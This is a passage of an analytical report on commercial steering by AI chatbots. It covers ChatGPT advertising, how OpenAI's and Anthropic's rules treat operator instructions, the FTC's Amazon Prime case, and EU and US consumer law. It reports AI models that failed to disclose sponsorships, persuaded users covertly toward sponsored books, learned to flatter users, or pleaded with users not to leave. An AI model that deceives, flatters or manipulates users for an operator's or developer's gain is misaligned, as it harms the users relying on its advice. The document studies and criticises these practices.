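Outsiders can study the advertisements because ChatGPT labels them and shows them to users. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) is a large-scale analysis of who sees them on the free and low-cost plans. Such work can reveal whether some groups see more advertisements than others, or different ones. It provides only indirect evidence about whether ChatGPT's answers are independent of advertising, since the answers could be biased or honest however evenly the advertisements are distributed.

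*OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), published by OpenAI, reports that WeightWatchers paid 15.3% less for each new customer through ChatGPT than through its search advertising overall. That comparison includes customers who might have signed up anyway. OpenAI is also working with measurement companies on experiments that avoid this problem by comparing regions with and without advertisements. One of these companies, WorkMagic, found a statistically significant rise in sales for a wellness brand called Dose. Both results measure gains to advertisers and don't show whether buyers were satisfied with their purchases.

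In March, OpenAI reported that advertisements had no effect on its own measures of user trust and that few people dismissed the ads. In August, it said that its measures of trust and relevance remained strong. It gave no figures. Steady trust is also weak evidence that answers are independent of advertising, because Tang and colleagues' study of hidden advertisements suggests that users who are unaware of the bias trust a biased answer just as much as an unbiased one.

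In a November 2026 study of 12 models, the models chose a drug 47.6% of the time after reading a labelled advertisement for it, up from 35% without the advertisement. Labels are meant to help readers discount advertisers' claims, but these models evidently did not discount them enough.

The 12.6-point rise is not an estimate of bias in ordinary ChatGPT answers, because ChatGPT's normal arrangement differs from that experiment. Most importantly, OpenAI says that the model that writes the answer works separately from the system that picks the advertisement, so the advertisement should not influence the answer. Also, the health products that OpenAI may allow approved companies to advertise in the United States include supplements, dental services and medical tests, but not medicines.

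ChatGPT more closely resembles the experiment when a user asks it about an advertisement. MediaPost's *Simo* describes an "Ask ChatGPT" button that gives the model the advertisement to comment on, along with information about the user. Fidji Simo, the OpenAI executive who announced the advertising programme, said she thought this would "reinforce neutrality". It could if ChatGPT's answers are frank about poor products, but the button also puts the advertiser's words in front of the model just before it answers. The drug study is a good reason to test how the model responds.

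Another new format openly drops the separation between answers and advertising. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced tests of Sponsored Agents in September. A user who clicks an advertisement can start a conversation with an agent that the business sponsors. Answer independence does not protect the user there, because the agent works for the seller. Judging by Salvi and colleagues' experiment, a label may not help much either. Users who have just been trusting ChatGPT's advice may find it hard to become wary of a sales agent.

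### The argument over incentives

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in February as the test began. She objected mainly to what the first advertisements would lead to. She argued that OpenAI might well follow its principles at first, but that a company has more reason to loosen its limits on ads as it grows more dependent on advertising revenue.

Suppose a small change to ChatGPT's answers would raise advertising revenue by 5%. At the pace OpenAI reported in August, the change would bring in $50 million a year, hardly enough to justify risking a scandal. If the business grew to twenty times that size, the same change would bring in $1 billion a year. Advertising revenue of a dollar per user leaves plenty of room for such growth, and public companies like Meta have spent years increasing their revenue per user.

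In January, OpenAI said that advertisements could not appear near topics like health. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counted four changes to the advertising rules between March and August, and by August the company accepted some health and finance advertisers. The November policies exclude ads from conversations about a sensitive health condition that affects the user or someone close to them, which is a narrower restriction than January's rule against ads near health topics.

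This only partly supports Hitzig. OpenAI described the January limits as rules for the test and said in February that it would expand as its safeguards matured. An advertisement for a dentist beneath a question about toothpaste does little harm. OpenAI also has not changed the wording of its most important promise, answer independence. Still, it has relaxed the limits that it could profit from relaxing.

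OpenAI can answer that biasing ChatGPT's answers would hurt its own business. People use ChatGPT because they trust it, and advertisers pay to reach those people, so a larger advertising business would have more to lose from a scandal. Qiu and Mei similarly argue that AI companies that can explain how commercial influence works in their products are better placed to keep users' trust. This gives OpenAI a reason to avoid bias that users would notice, but it offers little protection against bias too slight or too spread out to notice, and the experiments on shopping assistants suggest that people miss quite a lot of bias.

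Anthropic has refused to put advertising in its chatbot, Claude. According to Qiu and Mei, it promises no sponsored links beside conversations, no influence from advertisers on Claude's responses and no product placements that the user did not ask for. It promoted the decision in a Super Bowl commercial that Localogy calls a "not-so-subtle swipe" at OpenAI. The policy is easier to check than OpenAI's in one way, because a single sponsored link would break it. Secret payments for favourable answers would be as hard to detect in Claude as in ChatGPT, but Anthropic has no advertising department and so no customers to make them. Refusing advertisements removes one motive for steering users, but others remain because Anthropic still has to persuade people to subscribe and renew.

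OpenAI's main defence is that advertisements pay for free access, which is expensive to provide. The company says that advertising lets it offer free users better models and higher limits, and it describes the free plan as a way to keep AI from widening existing inequalities. A student who cannot afford $20 a month, or even $8, may prefer a good assistant with advertisements to a poor one without them. Critics who would rather everybody paid have to explain how such a student would get access.

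The strength of this defence depends on what users get in return. In the menu example, Ana lost $2 a month to annoyance. She comes out ahead if the advertising revenue buys her a larger allowance worth $3 to her, but not if OpenAI spends the revenue on something else. In its January, February and August announcements, OpenAI did not disclose how many extra messages the advertisements have paid for. The defence also does not justify biased answers, and OpenAI does not claim that it does, since its case rests on advertisements paying for access without affecting the advice.

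### Checking answer independence

Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as how much a commercial intervention, such as a payment, changes the probability that ChatGPT recommends a product to a given user in a given conversation. Under answer independence, this change should be zero for every advertiser. Anyone can see the answer ChatGPT gives with the payment in place, but not the answer it would have given without it.

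An outsider can partly test whether advertisements affect ChatGPT's answers by opening many free accounts, turning advertisements off in half of them and asking the same questions in all of them. Because answers vary from one attempt to the next, detecting a small effect takes many answers. If ChatGPT names a brand in 20% of answers without advertisements and 22% with them, a researcher would need about 6,500 answers from each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

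Even a perfect version of this test would miss bias from training, which separate servers cannot prevent. If ChatGPT had been trained to favour advertisers' products, or conversations that attract advertisers, accounts without advertisements would get the same biased answers. A researcher could instead track how often ChatGPT recommends a brand before and after it starts advertising, and compare it with similar brands that never advertise. The researcher would need a public list of advertisers and their starting dates, as well as access to older versions of the model. Without those versions, the effect of an ordinary update or a burst of good reviews could be mistaken for bias towards an advertiser.

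OpenAI holds the most direct evidence. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights notes that users cannot check for subtle favouritism without access to the training data or fine-tuning process. An independent auditor would want to see which signals OpenAI rewards when it trains the answering model, and whether any of them depends on clicks, purchases or the number of advertisements shown. The auditor would also need the system prompts, a record of the information passed between the two systems, and permission to run the model with and without each suspect signal. OpenAI could provide this under a confidentiality agreement, without publishing its methods or users' conversations.

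Advertisers are closer to getting outside checks than users are. In October, OpenAI said it was developing pilots in which two verification companies, DoubleVerify and IAS, would assess whether ads appear beside suitable conversations. These checks would protect brands from appearing next to unpleasant content, but would not test whether a brand had affected the conversation.

Southern (2026) explains in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* that OpenAI's system writes the queries that match advertisements to conversations, and that advertisers cannot see those queries. This keeps users' questions private, but it also means that a company would have no way to know if its advertisements began to follow favourable answers more often than expected by chance.

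## The rules model developers set for operators

OpenAI's promise about advertising binds only OpenAI. Many other businesses build chatbots on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and some want the chatbot to promote a partner or keep customers from leaving. Both companies publish rules about which of these businesses' instructions their models should follow.

The arrangement has three parties. A developer trains the model. An operator pays the developer for access and writes the system prompt. A user then talks to the finished product and normally sees only her own messages and the replies. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, the company acknowledges that she may not know about the operator's instructions and that her goals may differ from the operator's. (Confusingly, OpenAI's documents call the operator the "developer".)

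### A ranking and an employee

The Model Spec of October 2025 ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them. OpenAI's system-level instructions come next, followed by the operator's, the user's, and finally guidelines that the model can drop when the context suggests it. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranking one, so an operator normally prevails over a user.

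On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found the ranking "fundamentally unchanged" (*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026). Constantin reports that most rules are still defaults that operators and users can change (*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026). KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes new guidance on memory, under which a preference the model infers from context never outranks an explicit instruction of the same or a higher level. For example, if a model remembers that a user likes to save money, an operator's instruction to promote the premium plan still comes first.

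Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) asks Claude to treat an operator roughly as a new employee treats an employer. Claude should follow reasonable instructions without being told why, as long as a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for them. Anthropic's example is an airline that tells Claude not to discuss the weather. A new employee would probably guess that the airline doesn't want to appear to predict delays. Operators get less benefit of the doubt for instructions that could do more harm.

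Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. The contrast matters most when an instruction seems unfair to users but breaks no specific rule. OpenAI defends its ranking in *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), arguing that if models obeyed only the instructions OpenAI thought good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Anthropic gives Claude more room to refuse, which protects users better if Claude's judgement is good but makes its behaviour harder for operators to predict.

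### Personas, secrets and lies

Both companies let operators restrict a chatbot to certain topics, promote their own products, give the chatbot a name and personality, and keep their instructions private.

They differ most on lying. By default, the 2025 Spec tells the model not to mislead users, either by false statements or by withholding facts that would materially change their understanding. An operator can override this with an explicit instruction. In one of OpenAI's examples, an operator has built a bot called Fred and does not want users to know that it runs on GPT-4. When a user asks, the model should follow the operator's instruction and answer that it isn't sure. OpenAI adds that using its models to mislead people may break its usage policies, the terms that operators accept, so it may penalise the operator later even though the model complied.

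Anthropic relies more on the model itself to protect users. Claude may decline to say which model a product uses, but it should not deny being Claude. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should basically never lie to anyone or deliberately create a false impression with true statements. Operators can't turn off this honesty requirement. They also can't have Claude claim to be human when a user sincerely asks, or have it manipulate users against their interests through false urgency, threats or emotional exploitation.

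A chatbot that hides what it can't do may keep users from looking for help elsewhere. Anthropic requires Claude to tell users what it can't help with, even if it doesn't explain why. The 2025 Spec's rule is weaker. The model must not quietly apply an operator's instructions in a way that misleads the user, unless the operator has marked them as confidential. For example, if an operator allows only metric units and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles, the model should say it can't answer in miles, then give the distance in kilometres.

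The usage policies cover what operators do with the models' output. OpenAI's policies of October 2025 prohibit using its services to manipulate or deceive people or exploit their vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced a new section on deceptive campaigns, commercial as well as political, which has been in force since 12 November. The section covers hiding who is behind a message and using fake accounts to amplify it, so it clearly rules out a shop generating fake customer reviews. It has less bearing on a shop that openly uses its own chatbot to pressure customers.

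### "Discuss only our products"

Four invented instructions show how the rules apply to ordinary businesses. The mildest is to discuss only the operator's products, which both developers permit. In one of OpenAI's 2025 examples, a shop tells the model not to bring up competitors and, if a customer asks about one, to steer the conversation back to the shop's products without disparaging the competitor.

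An instruction not to discuss competitors' products is fairly harmless because the user can see its effect. If she asks about a competitor's kettle and the chatbot declines to discuss it, she knows to look elsewhere.

The harder cases are questions the operator did not foresee. Suppose a customer tells a heating shop's AI assistant that she can smell gas. Anthropic requires Claude to give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk, whatever the operator has told it. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI commits to easy access to safety-critical information in its own consumer products, and encourages but does not require operators to do the same.

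Vaguer instructions leave more to judgement. In a 2025 OpenAI example, an operator describes its chatbot only as an agent for a recipe app, and the model should decline to discuss sports news because that would violate the spirit of the instruction. Claude should lean towards helping with tasks the operator has neither mentioned nor excluded. *Open Problems With Claude’s Constitution* mostly agrees, since the operator could have ruled out unrelated tasks, but it compares Claude to a customer service worker who would feel odd spending an hour on a stranger's coding questions. The paper advises operators to explain the reasons for their restrictions, because an instruction like "speak only in formal English" could be a rule about tone or a ban on French.

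### "Recommend our partner first"

Neither document prohibits an operator from putting a partner's product first. The difficulty is whether the model should mention the partnership.

Under the 2025 Spec, the model should probably disclose the partnership if knowing about it would materially change how the user sees the recommendation. The operator asked the model to favour the partner but did not explicitly tell it to hide the deal, so the honesty default still applies. But the model is also supposed to keep an operator's instructions confidential by default, and the partnership may appear only in those instructions. If the operator added "never mention the partnership", the model would normally comply, and the user's remaining protection would be OpenAI's usage policies.

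Adding that sentence would have less effect with Claude. Claude could leave out the partnership, because operators may have it withhold facts for business reasons, but it could not describe its advice as impartial. If the user asked whether the partner was paying for the recommendation, Claude could decline to answer but could not say no. The harm to the user then depends largely on how bad the partner's product is. Putting one of two similar hotels first does her little harm, but recommending a flight at twice the price may work against her interests.

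### "Do not mention the cheaper plan unless asked"

Suppose 100 people subscribe to a service each month. The basic plan costs $10 and the premium plan $25, and 60 of the subscribers need only the basic one. If the operator's chatbot describes both plans, everyone picks the right one and the operator earns $1,600. If it mentions the basic plan only when asked, and 20 of the 60 ask, the operator earns $2,200. The extra $600 comes from the other 40, who each pay $15 more for features they don't need.

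A chatbot can steer users without telling them anything false. Under OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, an operator's explicit instruction overrides the default against withholding important facts. Anthropic also lets operators have Claude withhold facts, much as shop assistants often don't mention the cheapest option. But Claude may not tell a user that the premium plan is right for her if it believes otherwise.

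Both documents leave the model to decide what counts as asking. "Do you have anything cheaper?" clearly counts. A user who says that money is tight and she needs only the basics has not asked a question, but she would obviously want to know about cheaper options.

In an example from OpenAI's 2025 Spec, a user on ChatGPT's free plan is curious about upgrading but short of money, and the model should tell her that the free plan may still serve her well. A root rule prohibits the model from pursuing revenue for OpenAI, but no equivalent rule prohibits it from pursuing revenue for an operator that asks it to. The same user may therefore get franker advice about ChatGPT's plans than about her phone company's plans when that company is the operator.

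### "Make them feel guilty about cancelling"

This is the easiest of the four for Claude. Guilt-tripping a customer exploits her emotions against her interests, and under the constitution, Claude should refuse to do it whatever the operator's reasons. Claude could still ask why she is leaving, offer a discount or warn her that she will lose her saved photos, if that is true, because Anthropic allows appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. It could also say "We're sorry to see you go", which is ordinary politeness, but not "after everything we've done for you", which is what the operator was asking for. Claude has to use judgement about replies that fall between those two.

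OpenAI reaches a similar result less directly. One of the Spec's red lines commits the company not to let anyone use its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation, and Mowshowitz reports that the red lines are the same in the new version. A script used on every departing customer seems to count as scaled. The 2025 Spec also has a more detailed ban on steering, which lists psychological manipulation and selective emphasis as examples. But that ban only covers a model pursuing "an agenda of its own", and here the agenda is the operator's.

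The 2025 Spec sets an additional root rule for companion apps. The model may not engage in a relationship that undermines a user's capacity or desire for human relationships, and it may not escalate emotional closeness on its own initiative. A character that begs a lonely user to stay would probably break this rule, even if the operator had asked for that behavior.

### From document to behaviour

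Developers put these rules into effect mainly through training. Anthropic explains in *Claude's new constitution* that Claude uses the constitution to generate training material, such as conversations in which the constitution matters and rankings of possible replies. OpenAI also trains its models to follow the Spec, and Constantin reports that the company is testing new methods for teaching the five values. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals", and OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

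OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) mentions early results on how well the company's models followed the Spec. Those results concern the whole document, and only a small part of it deals with operators who want to exploit users.

The shopping experiments come closer to testing these protections, although the researchers did not design them around either document. The models that Wu and colleagues tested usually did not disclose the airlines' sponsorship. A hint to favour sponsors is not an explicit instruction to hide the sponsorship, so under the 2025 Spec an OpenAI model should normally have disclosed it.

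Salvi and colleagues went further by instructing chatbots to persuade readers to choose sponsored books while hiding the persuasion. The 2025 Spec gives operators considerable room to issue such an instruction, but the instruction is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's rule against deliberately creating false impressions. Claude Opus 4.5 was about as persuasive as the other models, but Anthropic released it before publishing the constitution, so newer versions of Claude may be more likely to resist such instructions.

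Anyone who pays for access can run tests like these, because an outsider can write a system prompt just as an operator does. It is therefore easier to check whether models follow the rules than whether OpenAI keeps its promise of answer independence.

### Removing access

The developer can still act against an operator's account when a model follows an instruction it should have refused, or one that breaks only the usage policies. Whether that threat deters an operator depends on what the operator stands to lose. Suppose a guilt-inducing cancellation script brings in $50,000 a year, and switching to another developer's model would cost the operator $200,000. The script is worth using unless the chance of losing access within the year is above 25%. If switching costs only $20,000, the script is worth using even if the operator is certain to lose access at the end of the year. Switching may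 well be cheap, because operators can choose between several developers, and some models are free to download and run without supervision.

The developer also loses a paying customer when it removes an operator. OpenAI lists protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among the goals of the Spec. But, as with advertising, fear of a scandal does little to prevent abuses that people are unlikely to notice, such as a chatbot leaving out the cheaper plan.

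OpenAI relies partly on competition to protect users. Its 2025 Spec gives operators broad latitude because OpenAI trusts that those who impose "overly restrictive rules" on users will lose business. That is plausible for the first of the four instructions, because customers notice when a chatbot refuses to answer. It is less plausible for the second and third, because a customer who never learns about the partnership or the cheaper plan has no reason to leave. OpenAI also points out that people can always use its own products instead, but a user has to suspect that something is wrong before she turns to ChatGPT to check.

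In those products, the developer is also the operator. OpenAI writes ChatGPT's system prompt, and one of OpenAI's own instructions most likely caused the teasers that appeared in ChatGPT's answers in early 2026. Both companies have rules against favouring themselves. OpenAI has its ban on pursuing revenue, and Anthropic tells Claude to give the company's interests no special weight when it advises people. But each company would have to enforce these rules against itself, even though it would profit from breaking them.

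Outsiders see little of the enforcement against other operators either. Anthropic publishes reports on misuse, and its September 2026 report describes state media, propaganda offices and commercial firms that used Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. But such reports do not show how many ordinary businesses have told a chatbot to mislead or pressure their customers, how often the model refused, or how many of those businesses lost access.

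## Legal limits in the United States and the European Union

A developer can close the account of an operator that misleads its users, but it cannot fine the operator or order refunds. Governments can do both, mostly under consumer laws that predate chatbots. One of the largest American cases about steering, for example, concerned Amazon Prime subscriptions.

### Joining and leaving Amazon Prime

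In June 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, sued Amazon over Prime, its subscription for delivery and streaming. Prime cost $14.99 a month or $139 a year and brought in $25 billion a year. The FTC's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction* (2023) accuses Amazon of enrolling millions of people without their knowledge. Amazon judged the department that ran Prime by the number of subscribers.

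In one version of the checkout, which Amazon used until 2022, a shopper chose an address and then saw a list of delivery options. Amazon had already selected the fastest, which came with a free trial of Prime. The page did not give Prime's price or mention that the subscription renewed automatically. She then chose a payment card on a page that did not mention Prime. Next she reached a page she could not skip, with a large button that started a trial and a less visible way to decline. In 2018 the button read "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping" and the link beside it read "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping". Prime's price was in smaller print. The final page showed a total that left out Prime, even if she had just joined.

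Amazon called its process for cancelling Prime "Iliad", which the FTC takes as a reference to Homer's epic about a long war. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief, and Other Equitable Relief* (2023), cancelling involved four pages, six clicks and fifteen options, whereas joining took one or two clicks. Subscribers first had to find the Prime page, the eleventh link in the third column of a menu. There they opened "Manage Membership" and clicked "End Membership", which led to three more pages instead of ending the membership.

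The first page listed the Prime services the subscriber had used and invited her to use them again. The second offered her cheaper ways to pay. The third had five options, and only the last, "End Now", cancelled her membership immediately. All three pages had buttons for keeping the membership or getting a reminder later, and clicking either one ended the process without cancelling. On a phone, cancelling took at least eight clicks. Amazon introduced this process in 2016 and simplified it in April 2023, two months before the FTC sued.

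The FTC also obtained internal documents. According to Davis+Gilbert's *FTC Names Senior Executives in Suit Against Amazon* (2023), Amazon used the word "misdirection" for its practice of pairing a prominent sign-up button with a small link to decline. Value Added Resource's *FTC Takes Aim At Amazon Prime Subscription & Cancellation Practices* quotes the complaint's account of a meeting about accidental sign-ups. In that account, executive Neil Lindsay suggested making Prime as easy to decline as to join, an idea he called "scary". Russell Grandinetti, another executive, told staff to improve the process only "while not hurting signups".

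That condition ruled out most honest fixes. If some people join by accident, a clearer page will reduce sign-ups by preventing those accidents. A memo quoted in the amended complaint rejected "clarifying" the process because doing so would cause a "shock" to business performance.

### Unlawful or merely annoying

The FTC relied on its general power to act against unfair or deceptive practices and on a 2010 law, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act. The Act requires sellers of automatically renewing online subscriptions to clearly disclose the terms before taking billing details, get customers' informed consent before charging them, and give them a simple way to stop the charges.

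On 17 September 2025, Judge John Chun ruled that Amazon had broken the first requirement by collecting billing details before it disclosed all of Prime's terms. Courthouse News quotes him as concluding that "no reasonable jury could find in favor of Amazon". He left a jury to decide whether cancelling was "simple", as Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon Over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025) explains. The final order, reproduced in *Amazon FTC Settlement Information*, states that the executives who settled had the authority to control how people joined and left Prime.

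The trial opened on 23 September, and Amazon settled two days later, before the jury reached a verdict. Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025) reports that neither the company nor the executives admitted guilt, and that Amazon says it works hard to make joining and cancelling clear and simple.

| Practice | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Taking billing details before disclosing all the terms | The judge ruled it unlawful. |
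| Six clicks to cancel | No ruling. Amazon must now offer an easy method, the same one customers used to join. |
| A button that reads "No, I don't want Free Shipping" | No ruling. The settlement bans it. |
| Offering Prime several times, or a discount to people who are cancelling | No ruling, and the FTC does not list it among the practices Amazon must change. |

The last practice is probably just annoying, since a shopper who has to dismiss the same offer three times loses a few seconds but knows what she refused. A shopper who overlooks a preselected delivery option may pay $14.99 a month for something she does not know she has. Compliance with the Act depends on whether the customer learned the terms, agreed to them and could leave, and the Act sets no maximum number of clicks. The FTC had written a more detailed "click to cancel" rule, but a federal appeals court struck it down in the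 summer of 2025, according to Keller and Heckman's *Amazon to Pay Record $2.5 Billion to Settle FTC Claims* (2025). Courts therefore still have to decide case by case what counts as simple.

Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The FTC estimates that the unwanted enrolments and delayed cancellations affected 35 million people, so the refunds average about $43 each, slightly less than three monthly fees. The $2.5 billion total equals about five weeks of Prime fees, and Amazon paid it nine years after introducing the Iliad process. A company that expected this outcome might still find the design worthwhile. The required changes may cost Amazon more than the payment did, because it must now state Prime's price and show a clear button to decline, and it will lose the sign-ups that depended on confusion.

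### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The European Union has a rule specifically on manipulation by AI systems, Article 5(1)(a) of its AI Act. It has applied since February 2025 and covers both developers and the businesses that use their systems. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explain how the Commission reads the ban and call for a narrow interpretation because the fines are so high. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on how to interpret the ban (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

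An authority has to prove four things about the system:

- **Technique.** The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Subliminal ones work below or above the threshold of awareness, such as an image that flashes by too quickly to notice. Manipulative ones typically exploit biases or emotional weaknesses, and deceptive ones present false or misleading information.
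- **Distortion.** The technique aims to change people's behaviour substantially, or has that effect, so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- **Impaired decision.** It does this by appreciably reducing their ability to make an informed decision, which requires knowing the options, their risks and how the system may be influencing them.
- **Significant harm.** The decision causes significant physical, psychological or financial harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

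Manipulation can be covered even if nobody intended it, despite the word "purposefully". The guidelines include systems that learn to manipulate from their training data or from reinforcement learning on human feedback, which is roughly how ChatGPT learned to flatter its users in April 2025. Authorities therefore don't have to establish whether a designer wrote a chatbot's plea or the model learned it. However, the guidelines exclude manipulation that is "merely incidental" if the developer has taken suitable precautions, so a developer that tests for manipulation and tries to remove it has a defence.

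### A farewell and a flight

Two invented cases show how hard the test is to meet. In one, a companion chatbot tells a user how much her leaving hurts whenever she says goodbye. In the other, a travel website's assistant recommends a flight that costs $600 more than a similar one and doesn't disclose that the airline pays for the recommendation.

| Element | The farewell | The flight |
|---|---|---|
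| Technique | Probably met, because the reply plays on her feelings | Probably met, because true statements can mislead if they leave out the payment |
| Distortion | Doubtful | Probably met |
| Impaired decision | Doubtful, because she can see that the chatbot wants her to stay | Probably met, because she does not know why it chose this flight |
| Significant harm | Very hard to prove | Hard to prove unless the loss is large for her |

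It is doubtful that the plea in the first case distorts behavior, because most people who answer such a plea repeat that they are leaving. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, such pleas kept people 26 seconds longer on average than a neutral farewell. The ban can cover influence that people notice but cannot resist, so an authority might have a stronger case with evidence about users who find it unusually hard to leave.

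An authority would still have to prove harm. An extra 26 seconds every night adds up to about 2.6 hours a year, which is hardly significant by itself. The guidelines count cumulative effects and a user's vulnerability, and they give the example of a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and may lead to suicidal behaviour. But the authority would need to show that the manipulative replies contributed to the dependence, when the user may have been lonely before she installed the app and may have enjoyed the conversations. A long randomised experiment could separate these causes, but only the operator could easily run one. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a study by the European consumer organisation BEUC with Sciences Po, also concludes that Article 5 is of limited use against companion apps, partly because it is unclear which practices it covers.

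Distortion is easier to show in the second case. An authority could randomly vary which airline the assistant favours and see what people book. Salvi and colleagues ran that kind of test with e-books and found a large effect. The guidelines draw on European consumer law, under which even accurate information can be misleading if its presentation distorts the consumer's decision, so it might not be enough for the operator to argue that its assistant said nothing false.

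The harm depends on the buyer's finances, since losing $600 could mean missed rent for one traveller and little for another. Smaller losses are unlikely to qualify, even when there are many of them. If an assistant's hidden promotions cost each of ten million users €5, the users would lose €50 million in total. The guidelines do count the number of people affected, but they also require the effect on each person to be "material and significant". Commercial steering usually costs many people a small amount each, so most of it probably falls outside the ban.

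A payday loan is a stronger case because a borrower already in financial trouble can lose a great deal. Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI systems from exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, but it also requires significant harm.

For the flight, an authority would do better to use ordinary consumer law. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive only requires that a practice be likely to make an average consumer make a decision about a purchase that she would not otherwise have made. It also prohibits showing search results without disclosing that a seller paid for a higher position, and the authority need not prove that this affected consumers. In the United States, the FTC can similarly treat an omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their choice.

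### Rules for interfaces

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The ban applies even if users suffer no significant harm. The article gives three examples of practices on which the Commission may issue guidance: making one option more prominent, repeatedly asking for a choice the user has already made, and making a service harder to leave than to join. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its blue checkmark misled users about whether X had verified an account's owner.

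The article would probably not apply to Prime's checkout, although its wording seems to fit. It excludes practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or EU data protection law already covers, which include most of a shop's practices toward its customers. It also applies only to platforms that publish users' content, such as social networks and marketplaces. A chatbot whose replies only one person sees probably does not count, although an app where users share the characters they create might.

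To close these gaps, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026 (*Commission strengthens consumer protection laws, making them fit for the digital age*, 2026). The European Parliament and the Council of member states must still approve it, according to Telecompaper's *EU proposes Digital Fairness Act to protect online shoppers*, and they may change it.

EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes the draft law article by article. Article 10 uses the wording of the Digital Services Act's ban but would apply it to every business that deals with consumers through an online interface, including companion apps and shopping assistants. An annex lists designs that would always be unlawful, and the Commission could add to the list without a new law. The Commission could also fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for infringements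 that affect much of the EU. Article 14 would require businesses that sell virtual currencies to show what items cost in real money and to turn the currencies off for children unless a parent agrees. All the companion apps that Rauh and colleagues studied had such a currency.

The draft is weaker on steering that uses personal data. It would ban advertising based on profiling if the business knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, or if the advertising uses sensitive data such as health records. It would also ban personalised prices for minors and vulnerable consumers, but only where harm is reasonably likely. In its impact assessment, the Commission had preferred a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but the draft leaves it out. A business could therefore profile an ordinary adult to find products she will overrate without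 breaking either rule, though it might still break the general ban on manipulative design.

Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, find valuable ideas in the proposal but want parts of it clarified or improved. They list AI agents and personalised prices among the matters that still need study. An agent that shops for a user may never show her an interface, so a rule about interfaces could fail to cover the agent's choice of what to buy. If the act passes as drafted, businesses will have twelve months to comply after it enters into force.

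### Rules for pay algorithms

Consumer law does not protect people who work through a platform, but the EU's Platform Work Directive does. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. The directive covers automated systems that assign jobs or set the pay for them, so it applies to offers like Uber's. Platforms must tell workers the main factors these systems consider, how much each one counts, and how a worker's own data or behaviour affects the result. Platforms must not process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state.

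A driver who suspects that turning down low-paying trips will reduce her later offers should therefore be able to find out. But the directive does not set a minimum price for a trip, so a driver who learns how the algorithm works may still have no better offer. The directive also prohibits systems that put "undue pressure" on workers, but only for those with an employment relationship. A separate rule makes that status easier to establish by presuming employment when a platform directs and controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise. These rules do not apply to the British drivers in the Oxford audit because the United Kingdom has left the EU.

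### American chatbot laws

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think it was human, and must have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user to take a break at least every three hours. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

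SB 243 does little to stop operators from steering users. An earlier draft would have made operators take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. A chatbot can therefore beg an adult to stay without breaking the law, as long as she knows it is not human. New York's law, in force since November 2025, also focuses on suicide prevention and on reminding users that they are talking to a machine. The reminders in both laws would do little against a chatbot's plea to stay, since people in the experiments knew they were talking to a chatbot and often answered it politely anyway. Other states are considering laws too. JCOTS's *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), written for Virginia's legislature, examines two bills introduced there last session, along with the emotional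 harms of companion chatbots.

The FTC can act without a new law because its power over unfair and deceptive practices covers chatbots. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies with companion-style chatbots, including Meta, OpenAI and the owner of Character.ai, to explain, among other things, how they make money from engagement. The orders were part of a study and did not accuse the companies of wrongdoing. In October 2026 the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. According to CBS News, it asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Nothing public suggests that this inquiry concerns steering, though the FTC could investigate steering under the same power.

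### A duty of loyalty

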